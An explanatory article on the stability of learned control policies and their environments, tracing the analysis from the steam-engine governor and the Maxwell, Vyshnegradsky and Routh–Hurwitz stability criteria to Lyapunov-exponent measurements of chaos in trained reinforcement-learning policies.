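# State-space analysis of learned policies in changing environments

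## The policy and its environment as one system

State-space analysis is a method from control theory for working out how a system will behave over time. It describes the system with a list of variables, called the state, and a rule that turns the current state into the next one. Engineers have traditionally used it on engines, aircraft and chemical plants, but it also applies to policies. A policy is a rule that turns observations, and any memory of earlier observations, into actions. Some policies are written by hand, such as the one in a thermostat, and others are learned through training, such as the neural networks that steer walking robots or play video games. The environment is whatever the policy acts on and observes. Control engineers call the policy the controller and the environment the plant.

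A policy's actions change what it observes next. When a car drifts slightly left, its camera records a slightly different view of the road, and the next steering command depends on that view. The policy and its environment form a closed loop because the output of each is the input of the other. Åström and Murray (2008), in the standard textbook *Feedback Systems*, warn that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular in such a loop, so one has to analyse the loop as a whole. Feedback can steady a system against outside disturbances and variation in its own parts, but it can also cause oscillation or runaway behaviour. If the environment changes, for example because the road ices over or a robot picks up a load, the loop becomes a different system even if the policy stays the same.

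### The loop in equations

The state, in the definition that Åström and Murray use, is a set of variables that sums up the past well enough to predict the future. For the planets, positions and velocities suffice: anyone who has them can compute the later motion without knowing how the planets got there. Where chance plays a part, the state gives the probabilities of what comes next. With time counted in steps, three equations describe the loop:

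x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), p(t))

u(t) = π(y(t), h(t))

h(t+1) = g(h(t), y(t))

Here x is the environment's state, u the action, y the observation (often only a part of x), h the policy's memory, and p whatever changes in the environment, such as friction, load or users' habits. Substituting the second equation into the first removes the action and leaves a rule that takes the joint state (x, h) to the next joint state. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats trained neural networks this way, putting the state of a maze or game and the network's memory into one vector.

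Cognitive scientists have also described an agent and its environment as one system. In a 1995 paper on agent-environment interaction, Randall Beer, who studies simulated creatures, argued that the two are coupled dynamical systems, jointly responsible for what the agent does. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), he restated the point for nervous system, body and environment, arguing that behaviour arises from their interaction and cannot properly be credited to any of them alone. The variables need not be continuous. *Lifeworld Analysis* models the environment as a state machine and the policy as a map from states to actions, and together they form a dynamical system.

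Almost anything that changes over time fits this description. Beer concedes in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mathematical idea alone is too weak to be a theory of anything. The analysis starts when someone writes down f, π and g for a particular case and works out where the trajectories go.

### One policy in two environments

The smallest useful case has a single variable. Let x be the deviation from a target, say the lean of a balanced pole, and let

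x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with the policy u(t) = −0.5x(t).

The number a describes the environment. When a is greater than 1, a deviation grows if left uncorrected, just as a leaning pole leans further. The policy applies a correction equal to half the observed deviation, in the opposite direction, so the combined system follows x(t+1) = (a − 0.5)·x(t).

Under the policy u = −0.5x, when a = 1.2, the loop multiplies every deviation by 0.7 at each step, so a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.03 in ten steps. When a = 1.6, the factor is 1.1, and the same deviation grows to about 2.6 in ten steps and keeps growing. Deviations stop shrinking and start to grow as a rises past 1.5. The policy is the same throughout, so whether it is stable depends on a. Stability, the property that small disturbances stay small or die away, is therefore a property of the policy and its environment together.

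A policy can also destabilize an environment that is stable on its own. Åström and Murray describe a model fitted to an IBM e-mail server, x(t+1) = 0.43x(t) + 0.47u(t), where t is in minutes, x is the deviation in the number of requests in progress, and u is the deviation in the permitted number of connections. Without a policy (u = 0), x shrinks by more than half every minute. The policy u = −kx instead multiplies x by 0.43 − 0.47k each minute. A small positive k speeds the recovery, but once k passes about 3.04, the factor drops below −1 and each correction overshoots by more than the original error.

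The same logic applies to *Aplysia*, a sea slug that eats strips of seaweed. *Predicting Adaptive Behavior in the Environment from Central Nervous System Dynamics* describes a model of its feeding circuit coupled to its food. When the strips are not too long, the coupled system settles into eating one after another, but on a long strip the same circuit gets trapped moving back and forth. The model led the researchers to look for this failure in real animals, and they found it. They could not easily have predicted it from the circuit or the seaweed alone.

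### Fixed points, eigenvalues and limit cycles

A fixed point is a state that the rule maps to itself. In the scalar example, it is x = 0. A marble can rest at the bottom of a bowl or on top of a hill, and the definition of stability distinguishes these cases. A fixed point is stable if, for every positive distance ε, there is a positive distance δ such that every trajectory starting within δ of the point stays within ε of it at all later times. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and nearby trajectories also converge to it.

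Most real loops are nonlinear, but linearisation makes them tractable near a fixed point by replacing the rule with its tangent there. If z is the deviation from the fixed point, then z(t+1) ≈ A·z(t), where A is the matrix of the rule's partial derivatives at that point. After k steps, a starting deviation z(0) becomes roughly Aᵏ·z(0).

If A maps a nonzero vector to λ times itself, the number λ is an eigenvalue of A. After k steps the vector has been multiplied by λ to the power k, which shrinks to zero exactly when λ has size less than 1. In discrete time, the fixed point is therefore asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle of the complex plane, and unstable if any lies outside. In the scalar example, the only eigenvalue is the matrix's single entry, a − 0.5. A negative eigenvalue makes the deviation jump from side to side, and a complex pair makes it spiral.

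In continuous time, solutions behave like e to the power λt, so the test is whether every eigenvalue λ has a negative real part. Åström and Murray apply it to a pendulum with friction. Near the upright position one eigenvalue is positive, so the pendulum falls, while near the hanging position both have negative real parts, so the swings die out. These results hold only for small deviations, and proving return from larger ones requires other tools, such as energy-like Lyapunov functions. If an eigenvalue lies on the stability boundary and none lies beyond it, the linear approximation cannot show whether the nonlinear system is stable.

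A system may also settle into repeating motion. A limit cycle is an isolated repeating orbit, and it is attracting if nearby trajectories approach it. In the textbook's example, the distance r from the centre changes at the rate r(1 − r²), so trajectories inside the circle of radius 1 spiral out to it and trajectories outside spiral in. A frictionless weight on a spring also repeats its motion, but its orbits are not isolated, because a slightly harder pull puts it on a slightly larger orbit, where it stays. A system pushed slightly off an attracting limit cycle returns to it, though it may end up permanently ahead of or behind where it would have been.

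An attractor is a state or orbit that draws in nearby trajectories. *The dynamics of perception and action* (2006) interprets attractors as stable solutions to a task and repellers as states that the agent avoids. At a bifurcation, the pattern of attractors and repellers changes, which corresponds to a switch in behaviour. In the scalar example, a bifurcation occurs at a = 1.5, where the target turns from an attractor into a repeller.

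### Memory and learning enlarge the joint state

Suppose that the policy's reading arrives one step late. It stores the last observation, h(t+1) = x(t), and acts on the stored value, u(t) = −0.5h(t). Now x alone no longer determines what happens next. With a = 1.2 and x = 1, the next deviation is 1.2 if the memory holds 0, and 0.2 if it holds 2. The state has to include h, and the rule for the pair is

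x(t+1) = a·x(t) − 0.5h(t), h(t+1) = x(t).

The eigenvalues solve λ² − aλ + 0.5 = 0. At a = 1.2 they form a complex pair of magnitude about 0.71, so the loop is still stable but now oscillates. Starting from x = 1 and an empty memory, the deviation is 1, 1.2, 0.94, 0.53, 0.16, −0.07, growing at first and later overshooting the target. An analysis of the environment without the memory shows none of this behavior. At a = 1.6 one eigenvalue is about 1.17, so the deviation grows without bound, slightly faster than it did without the delay.

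If the policy's parameters change during operation, they are also part of the state. For example, the policy could be u(t) = −k(t)·x(t), with a strength k that grows while errors persist, according to k(t+1) = k(t) + 0.1x(t)². Suppose a = 1.6, a value for which the fixed policy failed, and k starts at 0.5. From x = 1, the deviation rises to 1.1, stays there for a step and then keeps shrinking, because k has passed 0.6. From x = 5, the first update raises k from 0.5 to 3, and the corrections overshoot. The larger errors increase k further, and after three steps the deviation is about 34. Whether the system recovers therefore depends on its starting point, even with the same environment and learning rule. The product k·x makes the system nonlinear, so no single eigenvalue calculation describes all of it.

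A policy and its environment can be simpler to model together than the environment is alone. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) compares the smallest models that can predict the environment, the agent and the two together. An environment model has to predict the observations that would follow any sequence of actions, while a joint model only has to cover what happens under a particular policy. In one of the paper's examples, the environment model needs infinitely many states because an agent could hold a certain action for arbitrarily long. The policy never does this, and the joint model is finite. However, a compact model learned from recordings of a policy acting in its environment may not hold under a different policy.

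### Three time scales

The loop has three timescales: the time a deviation takes to die out, the time the policy's memory or parameters take to adapt, and the time the environment takes to change. The training set-up that Li and colleagues use keeps the three separate. A task, such as a particular maze, stays fixed for a whole trial, which consists of several episodes. The end of each episode resets the position in the maze but not the network's memory. The position therefore changes step by step, the memory adapts to the maze over episodes, and the maze changes only between trials. The network's weights don't change within a trial, so it adapts only through its memory.

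If the environment changes slowly compared with the loop, an analyst can hold p constant, find the fixed point and its eigenvalues, and repeat this for the next value of p. In the scalar example at a = 1.2, a deviation halves in about two steps, so a drift in a over thousands of steps is slow by comparison. This method is least reliable near the edge of stability, where the loop recovers most slowly. At a = 1.49 the factor is 0.99, and a deviation takes about 69 steps to halve.

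How long each condition lasts matters as much as how often it occurs. If a alternates between 1.2 and 1.6 at every step, the policy spends half its time in an environment where it is unstable, but deviations still shrink because each pair of steps multiplies them by 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77. If a instead stays at 1.6 for a hundred steps and then returns to 1.2 for the next hundred, the proportions are the same, but a deviation present at the start grows nearly 14,000-fold before it begins to shrink.

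Adaptation can help with the long stretches if it is faster than the environment's change, but it can also be too fast for the loop. In the failure from x = 5 above, the policy's strength jumped sixfold in one step, before the effect of the old setting had appeared in the loop.

### Stability, reward and robustness

Designers usually judge a trained policy by its reward, the score that training tries to raise, but a high score is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. At a = 1.6, a five-step test that starts with a deviation of 0.01 ends at 0.016, which would score very well. After a hundred steps, the deviation would be about 138. A stable loop can also score badly. With a constant push of 1 added to the policy at a = 1.2, the loop settles reliably at 3.3 instead of 0. The sea slug likewise stays stuck on its long strip because its condition is stable.

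Beer measured how an agent's score on chosen tests can differ from its performance over the whole range of starting states. He used simulated evolution to produce an agent that moves sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Its mean performance was 99.83% on the 24 trials used during evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random starting positions. Performance fell mainly in narrow ranges of starting positions near the centre line and, for circles, in two wider ranges between the tested positions. The agent always catches a diamond that starts exactly above it, because the agent and task are both symmetrical and nothing pushes the agent to one side. A map of the joint state space shows these areas of poor performance, which an average over starting positions hides.

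Robustness in machine learning often has a narrower meaning, that a policy's output changes little when someone perturbs a single input. This depends only on the policy. For u = −0.5x, a misreading of 0.1 changes the action by 0.05 in any environment, but the later effect depends on the policy and environment together. At a = 1.2 the resulting error fades within a few steps, while at a = 1.6 it grows to nearly 6 over the next fifty steps. The policy u = −1.6x is less robust by the single-input measure because it reacts more than three times as strongly to the same misreading, but at a = 1.6 it cancels the resulting error completely at the next correct reading.

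## The steam-engine governor and the first stability analysis

Much of stability theory began with the flyball governor, which keeps a steam engine at a nearly constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and up, moving a sleeve that partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. The governor is a fixed policy that observes speed and acts on the valve, and the engine with its load is the environment. Because the balls take time to move, the sleeve's position and velocity depend on both past and current speeds, so they serve as the policy's memory.

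The idea for the steam-engine governor came from flour mills, where spinning pendulums helped control the gap between the millstones. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, James Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, saw one at the Albion Mill in London, and their firm applied the device to its engines at the end of the 1780s. Boulton and Watt tried to keep it secret, but the first copy appeared in 1793. *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 1868 about 75,000 steam engines in England alone had a governor.

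The speed of many of these engines rose and fell repeatedly, sometimes violently enough to damage the machine. Engineers called this fault hunting. When a mill suddenly sheds part of its load, the engine speeds up, the balls rise and the valve starts to close. The heavy flywheel slows only gradually, so the valve keeps closing while the speed is still too high. By the time the speed is back to normal, the engine is getting too little steam. The speed then falls below normal, the balls drop, and the valve opens too far. The governor always pushes the valve in the right direction, but the valve's position lags behind the speed. The engine hunts unless each swing is smaller than the last, so that the speed settles.

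### Maxwell's four kinds of disturbance

Astronomers ran into the same problem with the governors they used to keep telescopes pointed at a star as the Earth turned. Bissell credits George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, with showing in 1840 that such a system could become unstable. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell came to governors through an electrical experiment that required a coil to spin at a constant speed. Bittanti (2015) explains in *James Clerk Maxwell, a precursor of system identification and control science* that Maxwell had already used stability to study Saturn's rings. The slightest displacement would send a solid, uniform ring crashing into the planet, and since the rings have lasted, they cannot be solid and uniform.

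Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) describes the motion of a machine and its governor as steady running plus a disturbance, which is a sum of components. Each component can grow steadily, die away steadily, oscillate with growing swings, or oscillate with shrinking swings. A good governor allows only components that die away, with or without oscillation. For small disturbances, the equations of motion lead to a polynomial equation whose real roots give the components that don't oscillate and whose complex pairs give those that do. Maxwell's condition for stability is that every root has a negative real part, which is the continuous-time eigenvalue test from the previous section.

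Maxwell also distinguished moderators, such as Watt's governor, from true governors. A moderator applies a correction proportional to the error in speed, so if the driving power rises permanently, the engine must keep running slightly too fast to sustain the correction that balances the extra power. In a true governor, the speed error drives a separate moving part that keeps increasing the resistance for as long as the engine runs too fast, so the engine can settle only at its normal speed. Engineers now call this integral action.

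A governor with no steady error could still hunt. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a true governor with adjustable strength. As he increased the strength, the regulation became faster, until the governor began what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell derived a cubic equation for Jenkin's machine and found the exact condition for stability. At the setting where the dancing began, the real part of a complex pair of the equation's roots had become positive. The remedy was to hang a governor weight in a viscous liquid, unless the lubricating oil already provided enough resistance.

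He could not get beyond the third degree. A combination of Jenkin's governor with one by William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, led to an equation of the fifth degree:

n⁵ + p·n⁴ + q·n³ + r·n² + s·n + t = 0.

Maxwell found that stability requires pq > r and ps > t, but he could not show that these conditions were enough and left the problem to mathematicians.

### Vyshnegradsky's condition

Ivan Vyshnegradsky, an engineer in St Petersburg who later became Russia's finance minister, analysed the ordinary steam engine and its governor in 1876. His result follows from two equations. Let w be the engine's deviation from its normal speed and z the height of the sleeve above its normal position, with primes for rates of change. For small deviations,

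governor: m·z'' + b·z' + k·z = c·w

engine: J·w' = −F·z

Here m is the inertia of the balls and the parts that move with them. The coefficient b measures viscous friction, a resistance proportional to the sleeve's velocity, and k measures how strongly gravity or springs pull the sleeve back to its normal position. The governor's sensitivity c is the extra force on the sleeve per unit of excess speed. In the engine equation, J is the moment of inertia of the engine and flywheel, and F is the driving torque the engine loses when the sleeve rises by one unit. All six constants are positive. The joint state has three variables, z, z' and w.

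To eliminate w, differentiate the governor equation and substitute the engine equation for w':

m·z''' + b·z'' + k·z' = −(c·F/J)·z.

Trying a solution of the form e to the power λt and multiplying through by J gives the cubic

m·J·λ³ + b·J·λ² + k·J·λ + c·F = 0.

Now divide by m·J and write the result as λ³ + a₁λ² + a₂λ + a₃ = 0, where a₁ = b/m, a₂ = k/m and a₃ = c·F/(m·J). Every cubic with real coefficients has a real root. Here it has to be negative, because a positive λ, or zero, would make the left side positive. Call it −p, with p > 0. The cubic then factors as (λ + p)(λ² + qλ + r), and comparing coefficients gives

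a₁ = p + q, a₂ = pq + r, a₃ = pr.

Since a₃ and p are positive, so is r. The two roots of λ² + qλ + r then have negative real parts exactly when q is positive. Multiplying out,

a₁a₂ − a₃ = q(p² + a₂),

and the bracket is positive, so q has the same sign as a₁a₂ − a₃. The engine is stable exactly when a₁a₂ > a₃, which in the original letters is

b·k·J > m·c·F.

With m = J = 1, b = 2 and k = 3, the left side is 6 and the cubic is λ³ + 2λ² + 3λ + cF = 0. The product cF is the strength of the whole correction, from speed error to change in torque.

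| cF | Roots | Each swing compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.65 and −0.17 ± 1.55i | 0.49 times as large | settles |
| 6 | −2 and ±i√3 | the same size | steady oscillation |
| 8 | −2.25 and 0.12 ± 1.88i | 1.51 times as large | growing oscillation |

At cF = 6, the cubic factors into (λ + 2)(λ² + 3), and the engine swings with a period of 2π/√3, about 3.6 units of time. Without friction, the governor alone would swing at the same frequency. At that frequency, the sleeve lags a quarter of a cycle behind the speed, so the valve is most nearly closed as the speed falls past normal. At cF = 8, the swings grow, in Maxwell's account, until the governor reaches the limits of its travel.

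### Why friction and droop help

If the governor has no viscous friction, b is zero and the condition fails no matter how gentle the correction is. The three roots of the cubic add up to −b/m, which is then zero. Since one root is negative, the other two must have positive real parts.

The role of k is less obvious. Suppose that the load rises permanently by an amount T, so that the engine equation becomes J·w' = −F·z − T. In the new steady state, the sleeve has dropped to z = −T/F to let in more steam. To hold it there, the speed has to stay below normal by k·T/(c·F). Engineers call this loss of speed droop. Writing D = k/(c·F) for the droop per unit of load, the stability condition becomes

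D > m/(b·J).

In the numerical example, the droop has to exceed 0.5 for stability. It is 0.75 at cF = 4 and only 0.375 at cF = 8, where the engine would hold its speed twice as precisely if it did not hunt. A governor of this type with no droop would need k = 0, and then it could never be stable. Maxwell's true governors can be stable without droop because they have additional parts. In Jenkin's machine, for example, friction from the governor slowed the main shaft directly, in addition to the slowly accumulating action of the brake.

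Vyshnegradsky turned the condition into design rules, which Åström lists in *Governors and Stability Theory*. Heavier balls, less friction in the governor, a lighter flywheel and less droop all harm stability. The rule about the balls also holds when gravity alone pulls them back. In that case, making them heavier increases k and c in the same proportion, but these changes cancel and the factor m remains on the unfavourable side.

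He also rescaled time to reduce the cubic to φ³ + xφ² + yφ + 1 = 0. Two numbers, x and y, then describe any engine of this kind, so an engineer could plot the engine as a point on a chart and read off how it would respond to a disturbance. The stability boundary is the curve xy = 1, and xy equals b·k·J/(m·c·F). The three cases in the table have xy = 1.5, 1 and 0.75.

Vyshnegradsky's work reached engineers sooner than Maxwell's, partly because, according to Åström, Maxwell studied special governors for instruments rather than those on ordinary engines. According to the James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015), most people overlooked Maxwell's paper until 1948, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the new field of cybernetics.

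### Routh, Hurwitz and higher degrees

Cambridge set the criterion of dynamical stability as the subject of its Adams Prize in 1875, with Maxwell as one of the examiners. Edward Routh, who had beaten Maxwell to first place in their final mathematics examinations, won it in 1877 with a stability test that works for equations of any degree and does not require solving them.

The test starts by writing the coefficients alternately in two rows. Each later row comes from the two above it. To get an entry, multiply the first number of the lower row by the next number along in the upper row, subtract the product taken the other way round, and divide by the first number of the lower row. The number of sign changes down the first column equals the number of roots with positive real parts. For the governor, the first column is

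m·J, b·J, (b·k·J − m·c·F)/b, c·F,

and only the third entry can be negative.

Routh's test also settles the question that Maxwell left open. Consider

n⁵ + n⁴ + 2n³ + n² + 5n + 1 = 0.

Maxwell's two conditions, pq > r and ps > t, are necessary for the stability of a machine with characteristic equation x⁵ + px⁴ + qx³ + rx² + sx + t = 0, but they are not sufficient. For example, x⁵ + x⁴ + 2x³ + x² + 5x + 1 = 0 satisfies both, since pq = 2 is greater than r = 1 and ps = 5 is greater than t = 1. But the first column of its Routh table is 1, 1, 1, −3, 4.33, 1. The sign changes twice, so two roots have positive real parts and the machine is unstable.

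Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent test independently. In 1893 his colleague in Zurich, the engineer Aurel Stodola, was studying a high-pressure water turbine. Vyshnegradsky's method could handle a third-order model of the turbine, but a realistic model was of the seventh order, so Stodola asked Hurwitz for help. Hurwitz arranged the coefficients in a square array and proved that the roots all have negative real parts when certain determinants taken from the array are all positive. Enrico Bompiani showed in 1911 that the two tests are the same. Åström notes that neither Routh nor Hurwitz knew that the French mathematician Charles Hermite had solved the underlying problem in the 1850s.

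### Dry friction and large disturbances

The rule that friction helps applies to viscous friction. Dry friction, which acts between surfaces that rub together, instead resists motion with a roughly constant force at any velocity, and it holds the sleeve still until the other forces exceed a threshold. This sticking delays the correction, and the speed error can grow in the meantime. Bissell lists dry friction among the causes of hunting.

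Linearisation cannot capture dry friction, because the force changes direction abruptly when the sleeve reverses and has no tangent there. Vyshnegradsky's original model included dry friction, but he dropped it to derive his condition. He conjectured that the condition still ensured steady running from any starting state. In 1885, as Kuznetsov and colleagues recount, Henri Léauté showed that governors with dry friction could go on oscillating, and the Russian scientist Nikolai Zhukovsky later used this result to criticise Vyshnegradsky's approach. The dispute lasted until the 1940s, when Aleksandr Andronov and A. G. Maier proved that Vyshnegradsky was right about his own model, in which every trajectory settles if b·k·J > m·c·F, even with dry friction. The engine may not settle at exactly the normal speed, though, because the sleeve can rest in its normal position at any speed within f/c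 of normal, where f is the threshold force.

When the condition fails, dry friction can hide the instability. Furtat and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations*, studied a scaled model of the governor with stiffness A and viscous friction B, where AB = b·k·J/(m·c·F). They confirmed that AB = 1 is the exact boundary above which the governor settles from every starting state. With B = 1, all disturbances die out at A = 1.4. At A = 0.75, small disturbances die out but large ones may not, and at A = 0.5 the system is unstable. An engineer who tested the governor at A = 0.75 with only a small disturbance would see it settle and might wrongly conclude that the engine was safe.

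Furtat and Kuznetsov also report that self-regulation, the tendency of some engines to resist changes in speed without a governor, enlarges the stable region. Without dry friction, Routh's test gives the stability condition AB + BC(B + C) > 1, where C is the strength of self-regulation. The left side grows with C, which is consistent with the effect they report. However, one of their simulated examples of stability from every starting state has A = 0.75, B = 1 and C = 0.1, which makes the left side only 0.86, so the system is unstable without dry friction. The example is doubtful because dry friction is a bounded force and cannot contain a large enough oscillation in such a system.

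Andronov and Maier's proof covers one model, and other governors can hunt even when they pass the linear stability test. Kuznetsov and colleagues mention that a Watt governor with a servo motor, an auxiliary motor that moves the valve, can produce oscillations that linear analysis would rule out. Hunting can also occur without dry friction. In *Bifurcation Analysis of the Watt Governor System*, Sotomayor, Mello and Braga included only viscous friction and kept the sines and squares that the linear equations replace with straight lines. For some settings, they found an attracting limit cycle alongside the stable steady speed, so a small disturbance dies away but a larger one can leave the engine hunting indefinitely.

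These results bear on the common claim that hunting became worse in the nineteenth century because better machining removed the friction that had steadied earlier machines. The claim may be right, but there is little evidence for it. Sotomayor and colleagues repeat a version from earlier histories, in which improvements in engineering design made governors less reliable towards the middle of the century, but they give no measurements. The mechanism is plausible for viscous friction, because lowering b reduces the left side of the condition, and Maxwell observed that the resistance of lubricating oil was sometimes enough to stop oscillations. But smoother joints also have less dry friction, and reducing dry friction can make hunting less likely. A lighter flywheel or a smaller droop would also have made hunting worse without any change in machining.

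### From governors to learned policies

As with the governor, a learned policy that corrects in the right direction can still destabilise the loop if the correction is too strong for its delay. Testing only whether a driving policy steers left when the car is too far right, and right when it is too far left, would miss this problem. The governor at cF = 8 would pass the equivalent test. The trade-off between droop and stability can also return in training, because a reward based only on the steady error after a change in load favours a larger cF, which moves the policy towards hunting.

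The method itself is harder to transfer. Vyshnegradsky knew the equations of both the engine and the governor, and each letter stood for a part that an engineer could change. The weights of a neural network rarely have such a meaning, and the equations of its environment are often unknown. (Later writers have nonetheless used the governor to argue about whether a policy needs internal representations at all.)

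The governor also has only three state variables, whereas a network's memory may have hundreds. The degree of the polynomial equals the number of state variables, and the roots of a high-degree polynomial can be very sensitive to small changes in its coefficients. Åström gives the example of x²⁰ = 0, whose roots are all zero. Changing the right side to 10⁻¹⁰ moves the roots about 0.3 away from zero. For large systems, engineers therefore compute the eigenvalues directly from the matrix. The old algebra can still work for small systems, and the same cubic appears in some loops where the policy adapts as it acts.

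Vyshnegradsky's condition also applies to one operating point, a particular speed and load. In the model that Sotomayor and colleagues use, the steady speed is stable when ε > 2αβ^(3/2), where ε is the scaled friction, α depends on the engine and the linkage, and β is the load as a fraction of the engine's greatest torque. A heavier load makes the condition harder to meet. With ε and α both equal to 1, the same engine and governor have a stable steady speed at loads up to about 63% of the greatest torque and an unstable one above that.

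## Stability, oscillation and chaos in trained policies

Anyone with a simulator of a neural policy's environment can run the policy twice from almost the same state and measure whether the two runs converge or diverge, even when the policy is too complicated to study by hand. Researchers have used this comparison to find out whether trained policies settle, oscillate or behave chaotically.

### Lyapunov exponents

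Suppose that two runs start a small distance d(0) apart in the joint state space and are d(t) apart after t steps. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which they separate:

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (d(0) → 0) (1/t)·ln(d(t)/d(0)).

The scalar loop x(t+1) = (a − 0.5)·x(t) has a Lyapunov exponent of ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 at a = 1.2 and ln 1.1 ≈ 0.10 at a = 1.6.

A nonlinear loop can do more than shrink or grow. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, use a one-variable example in which the policy is u(t) = θ·x(t). With a factor p added for the environment, the loop is

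x(t+1) = p·(1 − x(t))·u(t) = pθ·x(t)·(1 − x(t)).

Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map. Its long-run behaviour depends only on the product pθ.

| pθ | Long-run behaviour | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | settles at 0.64 | −0.22 |
| 3.2 | alternates between 0.51 and 0.80 | −0.92 |
| 4 | never repeats, but stays between 0 and 1 | 0.69 |

A negative Lyapunov exponent means that nearby runs converge to a fixed point or a repeating orbit. When the exponent is zero, their separation neither grows nor shrinks exponentially. At pθ = 4 the separation doubles at each step on average, so a difference of 10⁻⁴ grows to the size of the whole range in about 13 steps. The motion is chaotic because it stays bounded while small differences grow exponentially. The policy u = 2.8x is stable when p = 1 but chaotic when p = 10/7.

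A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each state variable. A tiny ball of starting states stretches into an ellipsoid as the system runs, and each exponent is the growth rate of one axis. The largest exponent is the rate at which typical neighbouring states separate, and the sum of the exponents is the rate at which the ball's volume changes. If the largest is positive and the sum is negative, the ball stretches in some directions while its volume shrinks. If the trajectories also stay within a bounded region, the stretched ball must repeatedly fold back on itself, which produces chaos.

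Boundedness needs a separate check because the sign of the sum of the exponents does not determine it. A loop that multiplies one variable by 1.1 and another by 0.5 at each step has exponents of 0.10 and −0.69. Their sum is negative, yet the first variable grows forever. The logistic map at pθ = 4 remains bounded even though its only exponent is positive, because it sends two different states to the same next state.

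To estimate the largest exponent, an analyst starts a second run about 10⁻⁴ away from the first, lets both run for a few steps, and records the logarithm of the growth in their separation. The analyst then moves the second run back to the original distance from the first, keeping the direction of the separation, and repeats. Without this rescaling, a separation that starts at 10⁻⁴ and levels off at 1 would give an estimate of only 0.009 over 1,000 steps, however fast it grew at first. To estimate all the exponents, the analyst uses one perturbation per state variable and keeps the perturbations at right angles to each other so that they don't all line up with the fastest-growing direction.

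### Measurements on simulated robots

Young and Pugeault (2024) made an early measurement of this kind on trained policies in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, three reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a policy by trial and error to increase its reward. Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions. The seven tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. For each pairing of algorithm and task, they trained three policies, perturbed 20 states by 10⁻⁴ and followed the perturbations for 1,000 steps.

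SAC and TD3 had negative Lyapunov exponents on the point-mass and pole tasks, while Dreamer V3 had small positive ones. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms had positive largest exponents and negative sums. An agent that took no action had an exponent of zero on every task, so the sensitivity came from connecting the policies to the bodies. The calculation for Dreamer V3 perturbed only part of the joint state, because it covered the environment's state variables but not the policy's memory.

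In one demonstration, a SAC policy controlled a walker whose torso started up to 5×10⁻⁴ degrees off its original angle. The runs separated visibly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed substantially. Both the simulator and the policy were deterministic, so only the initial tilt could have caused the difference.

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault had Dreamer V3's model predict three possible futures from the same state and penalised the policy for the variance among them. The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks, but it became negative only for the point mass. It fell from 0.169 to 0.065 for the standing walker and from 0.161 to 0.141 for the walking one. The penalty also improved performance under noisy observations in four of the six tasks tested with noise, but these gains did not closely match the changes in the exponent. The pole swing-up policy became more robust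 to noise although its exponent rose. Performance under noise did not improve for the standing walker, even though its exponent fell by more than half. The exponent describes infinitesimal disturbances, and the noise in these tests was often large.

The same two researchers repeated the finding in *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), which measured policies trained with SAC and PPO, another common algorithm, on three walker and three humanoid tasks. Every average exponent was positive. They attribute this to rewards that specify only part of the state. The reward for humanoid walking depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, so a policy can score well while the limbs follow different paths in different runs. The pole-balancing reward, by contrast, favours keeping the whole system in one place.

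To remedy this, they picked the highest-scoring of 128 runs and continued training with a reward for following it in every observed variable. This reduced SAC's exponents by factors of about 8 to 56. They also report a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO, but in their own figures the exponent rose slightly on the walker's walking task and fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 3.2 elsewhere.

### Chaos and reward

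A chaotic policy can still perform well. Dreamer V3 averaged 979 out of 1,000 at balancing the pole with an exponent of 0.025. The pole and cart never came to rest, but they stayed in a region where the reward was high. Young and Pugeault also computed exponents for the sequence of rewards. On the point-mass and pole tasks, these were negative for all three algorithms, including Dreamer V3. On the walker and cheetah tasks, they were positive, so the motion did reach states with different rewards.

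The 2026 results on humanoid walking make the point more sharply:

| Policy | Exponent | Score out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.192 | 920 |
| SAC after stabilising | 0.003 | 940 |
| PPO | 0.012 | 28 |
| PPO after stabilising | 0.005 | 4 |

The PPO humanoids barely scored, yet their exponents were far lower than that of the chaotic but successful SAC policy. This is probably because a fallen humanoid has few ways to amplify a disturbance. A low exponent is useful evidence only once the policy is known to do its task.

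A body can also be unstable without the closed loop being chaotic. An open-loop exponent measures how fast disturbances grow when the policy cannot change its actions to correct them. In the scalar loop at a = 1.2, it is ln 1.2, or 0.18, while the closed-loop exponent is −0.36. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents only for seeking states with large positive open-loop exponents. The agents learned to swing up single, double and triple pendulums and hold them almost fully upright. The body is most unstable when upright, so a policy that stands well needs to visit such states and suppress the instability by feedback.

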